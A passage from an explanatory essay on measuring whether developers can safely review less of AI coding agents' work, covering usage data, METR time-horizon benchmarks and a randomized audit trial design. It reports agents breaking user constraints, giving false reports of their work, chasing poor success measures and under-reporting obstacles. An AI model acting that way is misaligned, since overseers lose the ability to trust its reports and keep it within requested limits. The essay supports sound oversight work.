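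Still, some of the fall may be real progress. If an agent repairs its own bug while building a feature, there is no separate session for fixing it. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose over the seven months, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%, so people seem to have had better results on bigger jobs.

### Evidence against a decline

Baumann and colleagues tracked interruptions, pushback and the agent's own questions in SWE-chat from January to September 2026. All three stayed relatively stable, although several stronger models came out in those months. Pushback was 41% of turns in the first release of the data, in April, and 46% in the second, in September. The second release has more than three times as many sessions, from a much wider range of projects, so the difference isn't good evidence that pushback rose.

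These stable rates don't contradict the decline that Tang and colleagues found. The two periods overlap by only four months, and pushback includes changes of mind and matters of taste, which a better agent doesn't prevent. Developers may also start to complain about smaller problems, such as a page's margins, once the basics work.

Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' data, while the shares of wrong diagnoses, unrequested work and faulty code shrank. A type of failure can become less frequent even as its share grows, if the total falls fast enough. For example, if breakdowns drop from 14 to 6 per 100 turns while broken constraints go from 30% to 50% of them, broken constraints fall from 4.2 to 3 per 100 turns.

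The change in the mix matters more for anyone who wants to stop reading the code, because on this evidence agents have improved less at respecting limits and reporting honestly than at writing correct code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because passing tests is easier to reward than keeping to a request. The growth in broken constraints appears both in editors and on the command line, but the growth in false reports is not statistically significant in either setting alone.

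Vibe coding rose from under 20% of SWE-chat sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. The share of agents' code that developers committed also rose between the two releases, from 44% to 59%. Agents may be writing better code, or people may be checking it less.

The stable pushback rate doesn't settle this, because developers can't object to flaws they haven't noticed, such as the security problems that Semgrep finds more often in vibe-coded commits.

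Longer turns aren't clear evidence that correction is falling either. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from people trusting the agent with bigger jobs. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, possibly because many new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

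The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout. It has also been fairly stable in SWE-chat, while the longest turns have fluctuated. A faster model finishes the same job in less time, so turns can get shorter even as agents take on more work.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Benchmarks show much faster progress than these usage data. METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR has skilled people attempt each task and uses their times as a measure of its difficulty. It then estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures.

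The latest results are from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A developer who gives an agent ten 27-hour tasks of this kind should expect about five failures, and has to check the work to find them. Retrying doesn't always help. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt for about a third, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team may therefore be able to learn which of its own tasks an agent handles reliably.

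The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% reliability and just over an hour for 80%, a ratio of about 14. If that ratio held for the newest models, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about two hours at 80%, and the agent would fail one in five tasks of that length.

METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. A 14-fold increase is about 3.8 doublings, which would take 14 months at the current pace, so models would succeed on 80% of today's 27-hour tasks around the start of 2028.

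METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The fitted curve does imply a horizon for any success rate *p*:

*t*ₚ = *t*₅₀ × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ

Here *t*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and *k* is larger when success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The two estimates for Opus 4.6 give a *k* of about 1.89, which implies horizons of about 14 minutes at 90% success and 3 minutes at 95%.

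These extrapolations may be far off. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI. A model that gets 95% of 3-minute tasks right may therefore do nearly as well on 30-minute ones.

The 50% horizons are uncertain too. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that varying the assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of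 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore better established than the horizons themselves, which developers need to know when deciding what to delegate.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and a program can score the result. A model's horizon therefore reflects how often it makes mistakes on clear tasks, and gives little information about how well it handles unstated wishes. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

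In METR's June 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it focused on poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. In the November tests, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

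Results are similar for everyday office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Trials that measure people's time

In early 2025, METR also measured how long 16 experienced open-source developers took to complete 246 tasks in their own projects, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to time supervision instead of asking people to estimate it.

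METR published an update on this research in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. This problem should get worse as agents improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

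A later pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone an agent. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making them 1.8 times as fast.

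Active hours measure the work of supervision more closely than a count of corrections does, although they also include planning and reading. But the pilot compares two models on a single task with a measurable goal, so it can't show how much time people would save on work where they have to judge the result themselves.

### A trial for loosening oversight

A team can't tell from any of these trends whether it can safely read less of its own agents' work, but it can run a trial. The trial should cover one kind of change at a time, and only changes the team can undo, because some faults will get through. For the online shop, changes to internal sales reports would be a sensible start.

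To set a baseline, people review every change as usual for a month or two. The team records merged changes, corrections, minutes spent supervising and faults that reach users. It writes down what counts as a serious fault, such as a wrong sales total or a violated instruction about customer data. Someone then carefully rereads a random sample of the approved changes to estimate how many faults ordinary review misses. Without this figure, the team can't tell whether unreviewed work is any worse than what it already ships.

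Next, a program randomly assigns each eligible change to normal review or no review. Comparing one month with the next instead would mix up the effect of less review with the effects of a new model or easier tasks.

**Random audits.** After the merge, the program audits a random sample of unreviewed changes, including changes that everybody seemed happy with. Neither the developer nor the agent should know which changes it will pick. The auditor compares each change with the original request, reads the code, tries the product and checks the agent's final report against the log. Auditors should also get some reviewed changes, without knowing which are which.

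By the earlier rule, skipping review makes sense when the chance of a serious fault is below *C*/(*d* × *H*). Suppose reading a change to a report takes 15 minutes (*C*), a reviewer catches half of the serious faults (*d*), and a serious fault takes 25 hours to fix (*H*). The threshold is then 0.25/(0.5 × 25), or 2%. If more than 2% of reviewed changes in the baseline have serious faults, the team should improve its review before trying to skip it.

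The table shows roughly how many audits it takes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the threshold.

| Serious faults found | Audits for a 2% threshold | Audits for a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 240 | 475 |
| 2 | 315 | 630 |

The team has to choose one row before it starts, because a team that keeps auditing until the numbers look good is likely to mislead itself. The first row is a strict test. If the true rate is 1%, half the 2% threshold, 150 audits have only a 22% chance of finding no faults. With 315 audits and up to two faults allowed, the chance of passing rises to 39%. A failed trial therefore leaves open whether the agent is reliable enough.

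Auditors also miss faults. The team can measure how many by planting some, and if the auditors find only eight out of ten, the team needs a quarter more audits.

At 20 minutes each, 150 audits take 50 hours. A team would have to skip 200 reviews of 15 minutes each to save that much time, so a small team may gain little. The team should also check that its total supervision time went down, because people may spend the time saved on reviews repairing merged changes instead.

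The team should write the rule for restoring full review before the trial, when nobody has got used to the time saved. A fault that does lasting harm brings back full review immediately. For other serious faults, the team can keep auditing one unreviewed change in ten and restore full review if the last 100 audits found two or more. If the true rate of these faults is 0.5%, a given set of 100 audits triggers a false alarm about 9% of the time. If the rate has risen to 4%, the audits detect it about 91% of the time. Auditing one change in ten takes 1,000 changes to reach 100 audits, so a team with fewer changes should audit a larger share.

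A team also needs to run a new trial when it changes the model or harness, because the earlier audits measured the old one. A newer model can be worse in some respects, as GPT-6.2 Astra was at reporting obstacles, and a team that had stopped reading the code might not notice. A team that audits ten changes a week takes 15 weeks to audit 150, and a newer model may well come out before then. The team can keep using the old model for unreviewed changes until the new one passes its trial.
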